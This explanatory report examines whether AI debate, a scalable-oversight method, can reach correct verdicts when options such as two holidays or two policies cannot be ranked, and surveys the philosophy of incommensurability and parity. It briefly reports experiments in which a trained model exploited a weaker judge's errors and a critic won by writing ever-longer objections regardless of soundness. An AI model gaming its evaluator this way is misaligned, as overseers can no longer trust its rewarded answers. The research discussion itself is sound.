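# Incommensurability and parity of values as limits on the verdicts of AI debate

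## How AI debate is meant to reach a correct verdict

AI debate is a method of supervising AI in which two AI systems argue for answers to a question and a human or AI judge decides who wins. Irving, Christiano and Amodei, three researchers at OpenAI, proposed it in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way to train systems more capable than the people overseeing them. They hoped that honest argument would win, so that a judge could identify the right answer to a question that the judge could not answer alone.

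The hope that debate will reach a correct verdict assumes that the question has a right answer, and often it does. But people also ask which job to take, which policy to adopt or where to go on holiday, and for some pairs of options, neither seems better than the other, yet they don't seem equally good. Many philosophers call such options incommensurable. The question of which is better may then have no answer that names one of the two, even though the rules of the debate require the judge to pick a winner.

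### The game and its purpose

Developers train AI systems partly on human feedback, which is limited by the ability of the person giving it. Irving and colleagues sort tasks by how much that person can do. If the person can demonstrate a task, such as classifying an image, the system can learn by imitation. If the person cannot perform a task but can recognise when it is done well, such as a robot's backflip, the system can learn from the person's judgements. Some answers, however, have flaws too subtle for the person to spot. Developers could train a second system to point out these flaws, but its criticisms may be just as hard to assess and may have flaws that someone must find in turn. In debate, two systems of roughly equal strength continue this process, criticising each other until the point in dispute is small enough for the judge to settle.

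In its simplest form the game has five steps:

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the whole exchange and decides which debater wins.
5. The reward is zero-sum: one debater's gain is the other's loss, so each maximises its own chance of winning.

The judge follows an instruction in ordinary language, such as to choose whoever "said the most useful true thing". The arguing matters mainly for training. Once the debaters have learned to play well, a user can take the answer given in step 2 and skip the arguing, so the advice people get is shaped by what the judge's verdicts rewarded in training.

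A forced verdict must name one option as the winner, with no tie and no answer of "neither". The rules of a debate need not require one. Irving and Askell (2019) mention in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* that a judge could declare ties. They expect many ties between strong debaters if truth-telling is the winning strategy, because a debater who contradicts a true statement would lose. Those ties would occur because the debaters agree with each other, so they are not evidence about whether two options, such as two holidays, are equally good.

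### What "honest argument wins" means

The proposal rests on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". An honest debater defends the answer it believes is true with arguments it believes are sound. A liar has to defend a false story against an equally able opponent, who needs to expose only one flaw.

A pair of debating strategies is an equilibrium if neither debater would gain by changing only its own. Irving and colleagues hope that at every equilibrium both debaters try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. One win by an honest debater is weak evidence for this, since a more practised liar might have won.

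The mathematics behind the hope replaces the human judge with an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time, roughly a time that stays manageable as questions grow. Call the debaters Alice and Bob. On a question q, Alice makes a statement x, Bob replies with y, and H outputs 1 if Alice wins and 0 if Bob does. Alice can be sure of winning exactly when

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1,

that is, when she has some statement that survives every reply. Longer debates add further alternations of "there is" and "for every". If the number of moves may grow polynomially with the size of the question, optimal play can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Without an opponent, a judge of the same power who merely checks Alice's answers reaches only the class NP, which computer scientists believe to be much smaller.

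For example, Alice states how many primes lie below some enormous number, and how many of them lie in the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half is wrong too, and Bob picks that half. They repeat this with the chosen half until a single number is left, and the judge checks whether it is prime. Bob can always expose a wrong total this way, and the judge only has to do some addition and one primality test.

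*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) states the guarantee more exactly, as two conditions that its protocol satisfies. Completeness means that if a claim is correct, its honest defender can win whatever the opponent does. Soundness means that if the claim is incorrect, an honest opponent can win with overwhelming probability whatever the defender does. An earlier protocol offered only a weaker kind of soundness, in which every dishonest strategy had a winning reply, but that reply could depend on the strategy in complicated ways.

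Both conditions presuppose a claim that is correct or incorrect. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, write a similar presupposition into their definition of a valid judge. For every question x there must be a unique label y such that

∃p¹ ∀r¹ … ∃pⁿ ∀rⁿ v(x, p¹, r¹, …, pⁿ, rⁿ) = y,

where v is the judge's verdict, the p's are the proposer's arguments and the r's are the responder's. If the only labels are "Alaska" and "Bali", one of them has to come out as correct.

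### A hypothesis about judges and tasks

None of this shows that people, or AI models standing in for people, judge well enough. Irving and colleagues say that whether their central claim holds in a given setting is an empirical question. Irving and Askell present the claim that optimal play yields true and useful answers as a hypothesis. They suggest that debate improves the judgment of anyone above some threshold of ability and magnifies the biases and weaknesses of anyone below it, though they admit that this is only an intuition. The threshold may differ from question to question.

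The evidence is mixed, roughly as this account would predict. "AI safety via debate" (2018) reported a clear gain on a toy problem, in which an AI judge had to identify a handwritten digit from just six pixels. The judge was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random, and 88.9% of the time when an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing them, with the liar committed in advance to one false digit.

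With human judges the gains are smaller. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), people chose between a true and a false statement about little-known technologies before and after reading a debate, and their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. A single AI adviser arguing for one answer produced no such gain. This is real progress, given that about half the judges began with a mistaken belief about the topic, but 57.6% is still not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from about 85% to 79%, a drop that was not statistically significant.

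Style can also move a verdict towards or away from the correct answer. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people judge debates about detective stories with known culprits. In most of the debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's speeches to exploit a bias, for example by adding jargon or length. They applied these changes equally to accusers of the culprit and accusers of an innocent suspect. Verdicts shifted by 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side. The researchers used only rewrites that had already swayed at least one AI judge, so the figure applies to rewrites chosen because they seemed likely to work.

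Training also affects how debaters argue, because they learn whatever wins. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Google model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as judge. Without an opponent, the model learned to exploit the judge's errors, and its accuracy fell as its reward rose. Adding a critic largely prevented this and raised peak accuracy by about two percentage points. But in early runs with no word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won on almost every problem, whether or not the solution was sound. A limit of at most 150 words restored the balance.

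Lechner and colleagues prove that, in some cases, a few wrong verdicts lead to disproportionately many mistakes in what the debaters learn. Even with a good judge, the case for safety would be incomplete. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) points out that it also depends on assumptions about whether training converges and whether the debaters explore enough strategies.

All of these experiments used questions with known answers (a digit, a fact about a technology, a culprit, a number) because the researchers needed them to score the results. Yet Kenton and colleagues list "subjective value judgments and tradeoffs", where a unique right answer is least assured, among the tasks that most need methods like debate.

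### Alaska or Bali

The best-known illustration of debate is a value judgement about where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska. From that answer alone, the judge can't tell whether somewhere better exists. Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one of them resigns, thinking that no further statement would change the judge's mind.

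The judge should not stop earlier just because they feel certain. After hearing "Bali", the judge may have felt quite sure, having forgotten about the passport. A debater also may not switch to a new answer. If Alice had responded to "Bali" with "Hawaii!", she should have lost, because "Bali" was already a sufficient reply to "Alaska".

In Irving and Askell's retelling, the debater arguing for Alaska runs out of replies and Bali wins, though neither debater has mentioned jet lag or the cost of the flight. A skilled debater is good at predicting which lines of argument would succeed, so if one loses, that is evidence that the other lines would have failed too. A short debate can therefore take the place of exploring an enormous tree of possible arguments.

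Irving and colleagues give a two-move argument for why the best destination should win. Suppose Alice opens with a destination that is not the best. Bob then names a better one, the judge sees that it is better, and Bob wins. Alice is safe only if she opens with the best destination. (If two destinations tie for first place, either is safe, provided Bob gets no credit for merely matching her.) Nobody has to describe every possible destination to the judge, because the threat of Bob's reply gives Alice a reason to open with the best one.

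The paper states explicitly that the argument works "if the human judge is able to rank pairs of vacation destinations", and repeats this condition later. Irving and Askell's version likewise ends early only if the judge can reliably decide between the two places. The condition requires that, for every pair of destinations, either one is better or the two are equally good, and that the judge can tell which is the case, at least with the debaters' help.

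The exchange about the passport helps only with the second demand, by giving the judge a fact. If there is no ranking between Alaska and Bali, Bob can name Bali without naming a better option, and Alice's answer can survive the debate without being the best one. Irving and colleagues remark in passing that a debater might argue that the two places are too dissimilar to compare. The rest of this report is about what a debate can still establish when the ranking condition fails.

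### Why a verdict may be hard to reach

Debate is well suited to cases where a judge hesitates because of missing facts or other personal limits. The traveller, for example, may not know about expedited passports, or may never have thought about January weather in Alaska. Irving and Askell add bias, lack of expertise and limits on how much a person can work out. They hold that a right answer still exists in such cases, and they suggest defining it as the answer the person would give with those limits removed, a condition philosophers call reflective equilibrium.

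People may also disagree about values, as when one traveller loves heat and another cannot stand it. Irving and Askell expect disagreements about what is good to persist between individuals and cultures even at reflective equilibrium. Each person may still have a clear ranking, but it remains an open question whose ranking should count, which is a problem of choosing judges and combining their verdicts.

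The remaining difficulty can arise for one judge who knows everything relevant. A traveller might have all the facts about passports, prices and weather, know exactly what each trip would be like, and have nobody else to please, yet find neither Alaska nor Bali better and not consider them exactly equal. The philosopher Derek Parfit thought that some comparisons are imprecise in a way that would remain "if we knew the full facts" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*). Ruth Chang, also a philosopher, denies that ignorance makes the central cases difficult, and argues this at length in *Hard Choices* (2017). Others reply that neither option seems better, or the two equal, only because of ignorance or vague words.

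This report covers only the last difficulty, where the options themselves cannot be ranked. It is easy to mistake for the others, because a judge's hesitation looks the same from outside whatever its cause. The causes differ in what would remove the hesitation. A new fact resolves ignorance, and having only one person judge removes disagreement between people, but neither helps when the options cannot be ranked.

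### Better, worse, equally good, and neither

Comparisons of value must be made in some respect. Chang, in *Value Incomparability and Incommensurability*, points out that even chalk and cheese are comparable in some respects, since cheese tastes better. She calls the respect that matters the covering consideration. In the holiday debate, it might be how good a trip would be overall for this traveller. If the question doesn't specify the covering consideration, one debater can win on cost and the other on scenery without disagreeing about anything.

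With a covering consideration fixed, the terms are these:

- **Better and worse.** A is better than B when it ranks above B in that respect, and B is then worse than A.
- **Equally good.** A and B are exactly level, so that anything better than one is also better than the other.
- **Incommensurable.** Neither A nor B is better, and they are not equally good, whatever the explanation.
- **Incomparable.** No relation of comparative value holds between A and B at all.

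A relation of comparative value is a way in which two things compare. "Not better than" does not count, because it only rules out one such way. If two options are incomparable, no relation of comparative value holds between them, so neither is better and they are not equally good, which makes them incommensurable. Incommensurable options are always incomparable only if better, worse and equally good are the only such relations. If there is a fourth, two options can be incommensurable and still comparable.

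Chang (2013) says in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)* that philosophers have used "incommensurability" for "a jumble of loosely related ideas", so readers of the philosophical literature first need to check how each author uses the word. The definitions above match the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry as Andersson and Hsieh (2025) revised it. The July 2021 version of that entry encouraged using "incommensurable" for things that lack a common unit of measurement, as Chang does. Incommensurable options in this sense can often be ranked. For example, giving a bonus to Oxfam may be morally better than spending it on a car, although no unit measures the value of both. Joseph Raz, whose work shaped much of the debate, treats "incommensurable" and "incomparable" as synonyms. Chang's claim that incommensurable things can be compared therefore doesn't contradict Raz's claim that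 they cannot.

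## The small-improvement argument and the case for incomparability

A judge who finds neither of two options better may think they are tied. If every such pair were tied, no options would be incommensurable, and a debate about them could end in a draw. The small-improvement argument is the usual reason for thinking that some pairs are not tied. If two options were tied, slightly improving one should make it better than the other, but in some cases it doesn't seem to.

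In her *Introduction* to a collection of essays on the subject, Chang (1997) sorts the arguments for incomparability into seven types. She calls the small-improvement argument the most powerful but rejects its last step.

### The argument step by step

The idea began in decision theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Leonard Savage hinted at it in 1954, and R. Duncan Luce published a version in 1958 that he credited to Howard Raiffa. In *The Good and the True* (1974), the philosopher Ronald de Sousa imagines a woman deciding whether to give up her virtue for money. She seems indifferent between keeping it and taking $1,000. She prefers $1,500 to $1,000, so she ought to prefer $1,500 to her virtue, but she doesn't. De Sousa concludes that the alternatives are incomparable.

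De Sousa's example is about what a person prefers, but in 1986 Joseph Raz applied the same reasoning to how good the options are. Someone could succeed as a lawyer or as a clarinettist, and neither career seems better. If they were equally good, a slightly improved legal career would be better than the musical one, but that seems wrong too. In Chang's version, the musical career is improved instead, by a pay rise of ten dollars, which hardly seems enough to make it better than the legal one.

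Call the options A and B, and let A+ be A with a small improvement. With the covering consideration fixed throughout, the argument runs:

1. Neither A nor B is better than the other.
2. A+ is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.
4. If A and B were equally good, A+ would be better than B.
5. So A and B are not equally good (from 3 and 4).
6. So A and B are incommensurable (from 1 and 5).

If the argument works, it refutes trichotomy, the thesis that of any two options one is better or they are exactly equally good.

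Premise 2 is safe as long as the improved option is no worse in any other respect. Premises 1 and 3 rest on judgements about particular cases, and a sceptic will say these show only that we don't know which option is better. Chang answers with a committee that must choose between Eunice, a metaphysician, and Janice, a moral philosopher, for a post that should go to whoever has more philosophical talent. The members have read everything both candidates wrote, consulted experts and argued at length. If they then conclude that neither is more talented, Chang says, they are reporting a finding based on evidence. Her example shows that premise 1 can be reasonable to believe, but it can't show that the committee is right, since careful people can miss a small difference.

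Premise 4 depends on a principle that carries a comparison across equal options. In symbols, where ≻ means "is better than" and ∼ means "is equally as good as":

(A+ ≻ A and A ∼ B) → A+ ≻ B.

Decision theorists call this PI-transitivity, for "preferred" and "indifferent". Chang derives it from a broader principle, the substitutability of equality. Under that principle, if two things are equally good, either can replace the other in any comparison made in the same respect.

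Raleigh, in *The Argument From Small Improvement is a Red Herring*, shows that even versions of the argument that leave the principle out and appear to need only logic still rely on it, because they treat "equally good" as if it meant "identical". Logic alone lets us swap a thing only for itself, so swapping two different things of equal value requires a principle about value. As this report uses "equally good", the principle is part of its meaning, so anyone who rejects premise 4 must be using the phrase for some looser relation.

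### Two policies

A numerical example shows how all four premises can be true together. Policy A scores 8 on liberty and 4 on welfare. Policy B scores 4 on liberty and 8 on welfare. Everyone accepts these scores, and what remains open is how much liberty matters compared with welfare. Give liberty a weight of w and welfare a weight of 1 − w, and suppose that every w from 0.4 to 0.6 is defensible. The overall values are

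A: 8w + 4(1 − w) = 4 + 4w

B: 4w + 8(1 − w) = 8 − 4w

so A wins only if w exceeds 0.5. Now add 0.2 to both of A's scores. The improved policy A+ is worth 4.2 + 4w, and it wins only if w exceeds 0.475.

| Weight on liberty | A | A+ | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5.6 | 5.8 | 6.4 |
| 0.475 | 5.9 | 6.1 | 6.1 |
| 0.5 | 6.0 | 6.2 | 6.0 |
| 0.6 | 6.4 | 6.6 | 5.6 |

Suppose we call one policy better than another only when it scores higher at every defensible weight, and call two policies equally good only when they score the same at every defensible weight. Then neither A nor B is better than the other, and A+ is better than A but not better than B. A and B are not equally good either, since their scores match only at a weight of 0.5.

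A large enough improvement does make A win at every defensible weight. If we add an amount d to both of A's scores, A wins whenever w exceeds (4 − d)/8. The lowest defensible weight is 0.4, so d must be above 0.8 for A to win there too. Similarly, B wins at every defensible weight once A has lost more than 0.8 on both scores. The ranking depends on the weight in the band between those two points, which is 1.6 wide. An exact tie has no such band, because the slightest improvement breaks it.

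The width of the band depends on how much disagreement about the weight is reasonable. If argument could narrow the defensible range to between 0.45 and 0.55, an addition of just over 0.4 would be enough. The band would disappear only if the range shrank to a single weight.

### The case for incomparability

So far the argument supports only the claim that A and B are incommensurable. Raz goes further and concludes that they are incomparable. For that he has to assume that there is no fourth relation besides better, worse and equally good. Chang, in *Against Constitutive Incommensurability*, describes the assumption as widely held, though she thinks it false. (Elsewhere she calls it the Trichotomy Thesis, which is not what "trichotomy" means here.)

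The best reason to accept Raz's conclusion is that it assumes so little. Liberty favours A and welfare favours B. Considering the two values together seems to show only that the weight lies between 0.4 and 0.6. Someone who thinks the policies must have a ranking has to believe in a further fact, such as that the correct weight is 0.53, although nothing about liberty or welfare seems to fix it there. Someone who believes in a fourth way of comparing has to explain what it is. Raz needs neither the further fact nor the explanation, because he holds that there is a ranking only where the values settle one.

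Incomparability of this sort is also more limited than the word suggests. A third policy, C, which scores 5 on liberty and 0 on welfare, does more for liberty than B but is worse overall, because its overall score is never above 3 and B's is never below 5.6. Chang uses cases like this against an older argument that options are incomparable just because they realise different values. Mozart and Michelangelo were creative in very different ways, but so were Mozart and a hopeless painter, whom she names Talentlessi, and Mozart was clearly the more creative of those two. A difference in kind is therefore not enough for incomparability. This objection applies to Raz's claim that some novels and war films are incomparable because they belong to different genres, but not to his conclusion about the two careers, provided that conclusion rests on the small-improvement argument.

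Raz also argues from personal relationships. Most people would be indignant if someone offered them a large sum to leave their spouse for a month. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Raz attributes this partly to what accepting the money would symbolise. He holds that believing companionship and money are incomparable is part of what makes a person capable of companionship. He denies that companionship is simply worth more than money, because then anyone who gave it up for money would be acting against reason.

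Chang replies that a belief may be false even if people must hold it to be good friends. She adds that the norms of friendship seem to require us to think that friendship is worth more than money, which can't be true if the two are incomparable. These replies are convincing, so Raz's case depends mostly on the small-improvement argument.

The most serious objection to Raz's use of that argument concerns nearly identical options. Chang imagines a second version of Eunice who is slightly more proficient technically and writes slightly less clearly. Neither version seems the better philosopher, and a tiny improvement to one need not make her better than the other. But it is hard to believe that two people so alike can't be compared.

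The same thing happens with policies. If A′ scores 8.1 on liberty and 3.9 on welfare, it is worth 3.9 + 4.2w and beats A only if w exceeds 0.5. If both of its scores rise by 0.01, it still beats A only if w exceeds 0.45. The argument applies to A and A′ as it does to A and B, so Raz would have to call two almost identical policies incomparable.

A defender of Raz could say that this sounds absurd only because "incomparable" suggests a large difference. Adding anything above 0.02 to both of A′'s scores would make it the better policy at every defensible weight, so very little is at stake. This reply is consistent, but it relies on A and A′ being close in value, which looks like a way in which two things compare.

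### Which step the rivals reject

Philosophers who don't accept that A and B are incomparable disagree about where the reasoning goes wrong.

| Account | What its defenders deny | What they can say about the policies |
|---|---|---|
| Full comparability | Premise 1 or premise 3 | One weight is correct, even if nobody knows which |
| Indeterminacy | That premises 1 and 3 are definitely true | It is indeterminate which weight is correct, and so which policy is better |
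| Parity or rough equality | The step from "incommensurable" to "incomparable" | A and B do compare, but neither is better and they are not exactly equal |
| Intransitive value | Premise 4 | A and B are equally good, and so are A+ and B |

The case for indeterminacy depends on the difference between "not true" and "false". Espinoza (2008), in *The small improvement argument*, holds that the argument does not distinguish incomparability from vagueness in words such as "better than". In the example of the two policies, A is ahead, B is ahead or they are level at each weight, so it is true at every weight that one of the three relations holds, though not always the same one. If the weights are different ways of making a vague word precise, trichotomy still holds, and the example shows only that "A is better than B" has no definite truth value. The earlier rule, on which a policy is better only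 if it wins at every defensible weight, leads to incommensurability because it treats "not better at every weight" as "not better".

Raleigh develops the point about premise 4. Standard decision theory contains both transitivity and completeness, which is trichotomy applied to preferences. Someone who trusts completeness more can therefore keep it and reject transitivity. On this view, A and B must be equally good because neither is better. Since A+ is better than A but not better than B, an option can be better than one of two equally good options without being better than the other. The judgements about A, A+ and B show only that transitivity and completeness can't both be true.

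The usual defence of transitivity is the money pump, in which a person with intransitive preferences would pay for a series of swaps and end up where they started, but poorer. Raleigh points out that such arguments assume completeness, so they can't help us choose between completeness and transitivity. Raleigh weakly favours keeping transitivity, but doesn't think the small-improvement argument gives any reason to.

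This choice matters much less for a judge in a debate. Suppose we call A and B "equally good" in a sense that doesn't imply that anything better than A is also better than B. The judge still can't name A+ the winner over B, even though A+ is better than A. If A and B had been tied in the ordinary sense, the improvement to A would have broken the tie, and the judge could have named A+ the winner.

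### Huge improvements

Even if neither of two careers is better and they are not equal, they may still be comparable in a coarser way, since both may be good careers. The philosopher Chrisoula Andreou raises doubts about the small-improvement argument and then considers a variant that looks more promising, the huge-improvement argument, in which A++ is enormously better than A but still not better than B. If there are such cases, it is harder to maintain that A and B are roughly equal.

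With the weights used above, the two policies are not an example of this, because adding just over 0.8 to both of A's scores is enough to put it ahead of B. If only liberty improves, A's liberty score has to rise by more than 2 for A to overtake B at a weight of 0.4. If weights as low as 0.01 were defensible, it would have to rise by more than 392, and if a weight of zero were defensible, no rise would be enough. A huge-improvement case therefore needs an improvement in only one respect and very deep uncertainty about how much that respect matters.

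Andreou thinks this argument can also be resisted. As long as each option can be classed as positive, negative or fairly neutral, the two can still be compared in some way, for example as both positive. Real incomparability would need at least one option that fits none of these classes, so the interesting failure would be in classifying a single option rather than in comparing two. She proposes a candidate, an option with a good feature and a bad feature that do not add up to an overall verdict, and supports it with a huge-improvement argument. Even then, she finds that an option's resistance to classification is not enough to make a pair strictly incomparable. Someone can still deny that incomparability exists, but only because it takes so little for two things to count as comparable.

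The strength of Raz's conclusion that the lawyer's and clarinettist's careers are incomparable depends on what counts as a comparison. If "both are good" counts, the careers are comparable, though not in a way that helps anyone choose. If a comparison must bear on which career to choose, Raz may still be right.

Other critics of incomparability start from the principle that anything good is better than anything that is not good. Risberg and Carlsson (2024) defend the possibility of incomparability against arguments based on this principle. The principle alone wouldn't rank the two careers or the two policies, since both options in each pair may be good.

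### How people judge hard cases

Philosophers had relied on their own intuitions about these examples until Messerli and Reuter (2016), in *Hard cases of comparison*, put them to people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. In the first study, 99 people compared successful careers as a lawyer and as an artist (the hard case), and another 97 compared careers at two similar law firms (the easy case). Each person compared the original pair, the same pair with two extra holidays added to one side, and the improved option with its own original. They could answer "better", "worse" or "neither better nor worse". The second study had the same design, with one dollar as the improvement; 105 people compared going out with friends and doing sport, and 104 compared two fitness clubs.

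The small improvement swayed people much more often when the options were similar than when they were different in kind. Among those who first answered "neither" about the two law firms, 84.7% chose the firm with the extra holidays, as people should if they think the firms are tied. Of the 42 who first answered "neither" about law and art, only 21.4% chose law when it came with extra holidays, and the rest still answered "neither". In the second study, 77.4% of those undecided between the fitness clubs chose the one that came with a dollar, but 60% of those undecided between friends and sport stayed undecided.

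The test thus separates most apparent ties from most hard cases, which a judge's initial hesitation can't do. It is less clear how many people accept the whole argument. More than half of the 99 people asked about law and art ranked the two careers at the start. Of the 33 who answered "neither" to the first two questions, 20 also said that law with extra holidays was better than law without them. The other 13 didn't treat the holidays as an improvement, so their second answer doesn't show that they had ruled out a tie. Only about a fifth of the 99 therefore made all three judgements that the argument needs, and the share of the 33 who did so was not significantly above chance. In the second study, the corresponding share was 70.8%, which was significantly above chance but amounted to only about 17 of 105 people.

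Messerli and Reuter describe people who completed the pattern as violating transitivity, which can sound like an error. These people violate the principle that if A+ is better than A, and B is not better than A, then A+ is better than B. Anyone who believes in incommensurable options rejects that principle. Premise 4 relies on a different principle, which applies only if A and B are equally good.

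The researchers also consider whether people answered "neither" out of ignorance of the options. Careers are hard to predict, but most people know what an evening with friends or a session of sport is like, and the same pattern appeared for those choices. People might instead be unsure of their own preferences. Messerli and Reuter find this implausible, since most of those who were undecided remained so after the improvement. But adding a dollar would settle the choice only for people whose uncertainty amounted to less than a dollar, and anyone much less sure how friends and sport compare would stay undecided. The results therefore don't refute full comparability, although the researchers suggest they do.

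Their third study tested whether people treat such options as incomparable. They asked 155 people to compare careers in law and architecture, and 71 answered "neither better nor worse". These 71 then said how many extra holidays, from 0 to 21, would make them choose law (36 people) or architecture (35 people). The average was about nine. They also said how important holidays were to them.

Messerli and Reuter reasoned that if the careers were strictly incomparable, people could choose between them only for the holidays, so those who cared more about holidays should need fewer of them. If the careers were roughly comparable, the number needed would depend mainly on how rough the comparison was. They found almost no relation between how much people cared about holidays and how many they needed (correlation −0.07, p = 0.586). They thought this favoured parity or rough equality over incomparability,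 but acknowledged that they had tested only one case and that other hard cases might involve real incomparability.

The two-policy example casts doubt on that reasoning. A needs more than 0.8 added to its scores to win at every defensible weight. If each extra holiday adds 0.1 to both scores, A needs more than eight holidays, and if each adds 0.2, it needs more than four. So people who value holidays more should need fewer of them, whether A and B are incomparable, on a par or roughly equal. A missing correlation is equally hard for all three accounts to explain, and may only mean that the questions measured people's attitudes poorly. The sample was also small enough that a real correlation of about −0.3 could have produced this result. The scale ran from 0 to 21, so nobody could answer that no number of holidays would be enough, the answer that would have pointed most clearly towards incomparability.

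## The view that any two options can be ranked or are equal

Full comparability is the view that trichotomy holds for every pair of options, so no options are incommensurable. Anyone who accepts it must hold that a premise of the small-improvement argument is false, however reasonable each premise looks. Most philosophers who have considered the view reject it, but linguists who study comparison mostly take it for granted. In *The case for comparability*, Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2022) argue that the linguists are right. They start from how people use words such as "better" and "healthier", and don't rely on a theory of what makes things good.

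### The Comparability principle

Dorr and colleagues call their principle Comparability. They state it for every adjective that comes in degrees. For "good", it reads:

If each of x and y is at least as good as itself, then x is at least as good as y or y is at least as good as x.

The principle's opening condition excludes things that the adjective doesn't apply to. The square root of two is presumably not as tall as anything, even itself, so the principle doesn't require it to be taller or shorter than the Eiffel Tower. The adjective must also keep one meaning throughout. A seminar and Fifth Avenue are both long, but one is long in time and the other in space, so neither has to be at least as long as the other. Fixing the covering consideration keeps the meaning of "good" constant in the same way.

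Comparability amounts to trichotomy for options that have value in the relevant respect. If each of two options is at least as good as the other, they are equally good, and if only one is, that one is better.

Dorr and colleagues call a pair of options "incomparable" if it violates Comparability, so their incomparable pairs are the same as incommensurable ones. Chang uses "comparable" more broadly, to include pairs that stand in a fourth relation, if there is one. Two careers could therefore be comparable in her sense and still violate Comparability. If the arguments for Comparability succeed, they refute both parity and Raz's incomparability.

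### Everyday inferences

Suppose someone says that Taylor's paper isn't as good as Kyle's. It seems to follow that Kyle's paper is better. That wouldn't follow if the two papers could be incommensurable, because Taylor's could fail to be as good as Kyle's without being worse. Dorr and colleagues describe three patterns of this kind.

| From | People infer |
|---|---|
| x is not as good as y | y is better than x |
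| x is no better than y | y is at least as good as x |
| x is no less good than y | x is at least as good as y |

These inferences seem just as safe with other adjectives, even invented ones. If Mary isn't as glof as John, then John is glofer than Mary, whatever "glof" means. They also seem safe with words like "funny" and "beautiful", which combine several qualities, so they should produce many incommensurable pairs. Overgeneralising from the many cases where the inferences work doesn't adequately explain why they seem safe, because "This is food, so it isn't a pecan pie" also works in most cases, and people don't treat it as logically valid.

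A believer in incommensurability could say that when people compare two things, they assume the things can be ranked. The inferences would then be safe whenever people would actually make them. Dorr and colleagues test this with "if" sentences. "If Ryan's Ferrari broke down, he would take it to a special garage" still assumes that Ryan has a Ferrari. But if Taylor's paper is better written than Kyle's and less accurate, someone can naturally say, "Even if Taylor's paper is as good as Kyle's, she will only get an A−," and nobody would object that the speaker had wrongly assumed the papers could be ranked.

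The test counts against this explanation, but people could still be wrong to trust the inferences, perhaps because they treat every comparison like a comparison of heights. Dorr and colleagues answer that our habits of inference help determine what our words mean, so a habit this widespread is unlikely to be a mistake.

That answer concerns what "better" means in English, and Dorr and colleagues accept that people can define other relations that violate Comparability. Logicians, for example, sometimes call one proposition "at least as strong as" another when the first entails the second, and in many pairs of propositions neither entails the other. The rule that one policy is better than another only if it wins at every defensible weight could define another such relation. Dorr and colleagues would say that a judge who applies this rule has changed the question, since people asked which policy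 was better. A critic could reply that the new question is the one that matters when choosing a policy, and the everyday inferences can't settle that dispute.

### A ladder of careers

The inferences in the table come close to stating Comparability, so someone who rejects it may distrust them too. The next argument starts from a principle that seems harder to doubt. Dorr and colleagues call it Strong Monotonicity:

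Anything good is better than anything that isn't.

If Kara is healthy and Sam isn't, Kara is healthier than Sam. This principle poses a problem for incommensurability when we apply it along a series of careers.

Suppose a series of clarinettists' careers differ only in salary, which rises in steps of $10 from $1,000 a year to $100,000. The best-paid career is good and the worst-paid one isn't. Let C be any career in the series except the best-paid, and let C+ be the one that pays $10 a year more.

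1. Some legal career, L, is incommensurable with both C and C+. This is the pattern in the small-improvement argument.
2. Suppose that C+ is good and C is not. (The reverse is impossible, since C+ is better than C.)
3. L is either good or not good.
4. If L is good, Strong Monotonicity implies that L is better than C, which contradicts step 1.
5. If L is not good, Strong Monotonicity implies that C+ is better than L, which also contradicts step 1.
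6. So the supposition in step 2 is false, and C and C+ are either both good or both not good.
7. The same reasoning applies to every pair of neighbours on the ladder.
8. So all 9,901 careers are good or none of them is.

The conclusion is absurd, because the top career is good and the bottom one isn't. Dorr and colleagues reject step 1 and conclude that careers are not incommensurable in this way.

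The argument resembles the paradox of the heap, which assumes that taking away one grain can't turn a heap into something else. Step 6 instead derives from incommensurability that $10 can't make the difference between a good career and one that isn't good. Supposing that there is a sharp but hidden line between heaps and other things therefore solves the paradox, but supposing such a line between good careers and others doesn't answer this argument.

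### Replies to the ladder

Carlson and Risberg's *In defense of value incomparability* (*Noûs*, 2025; first appeared 2024) replies to the arguments that start from Strong Monotonicity. Even if the reply succeeds, it answers only one set of arguments for Comparability. A believer in incommensurability must still explain why people so readily infer "worse" from "not as good".

The ladder argument needs both Strong Monotonicity and an unbroken series of incommensurable pairs, so a critic can attack either one.

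Someone who wants to keep Strong Monotonicity can say that the series breaks just where careers become good, so that no legal career there is incommensurable with both neighbours. Dorr and colleagues find this arbitrary, because music and law differ in the same ways at that salary as at any other. Similar principles also seem to hold for "very good", "extremely good" and "one of the best", and each would need its own break. Speakers can draw the line for "very good" in many places. If they could draw it between any two careers of different value, there would be breaks everywhere and the small-improvement pattern would never occur. Dorr and colleagues are tempted to accept that speakers can do this, but the objection is serious even if they can't.

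The other option is to reject Strong Monotonicity. Dorr and colleagues note that the philosopher Gustafsson does this for "good" because the principle conflicts with incomparability. In the two-policy example, suppose a policy is good if it scores at least 6 overall at every defensible weight on liberty (w), from 0.4 to 0.6. If 0.4 is added to both of policy A's scores, its overall score becomes 4.4 + 4w, which ranges from 6.0 to 6.8, so A is good. Policy B scores between 5.6 and 6.4, so it is not good. But the improved A beats B only when w is above 0.45, not at every defensible weight, so by these rules A is not better than B even though A is good and B is not.

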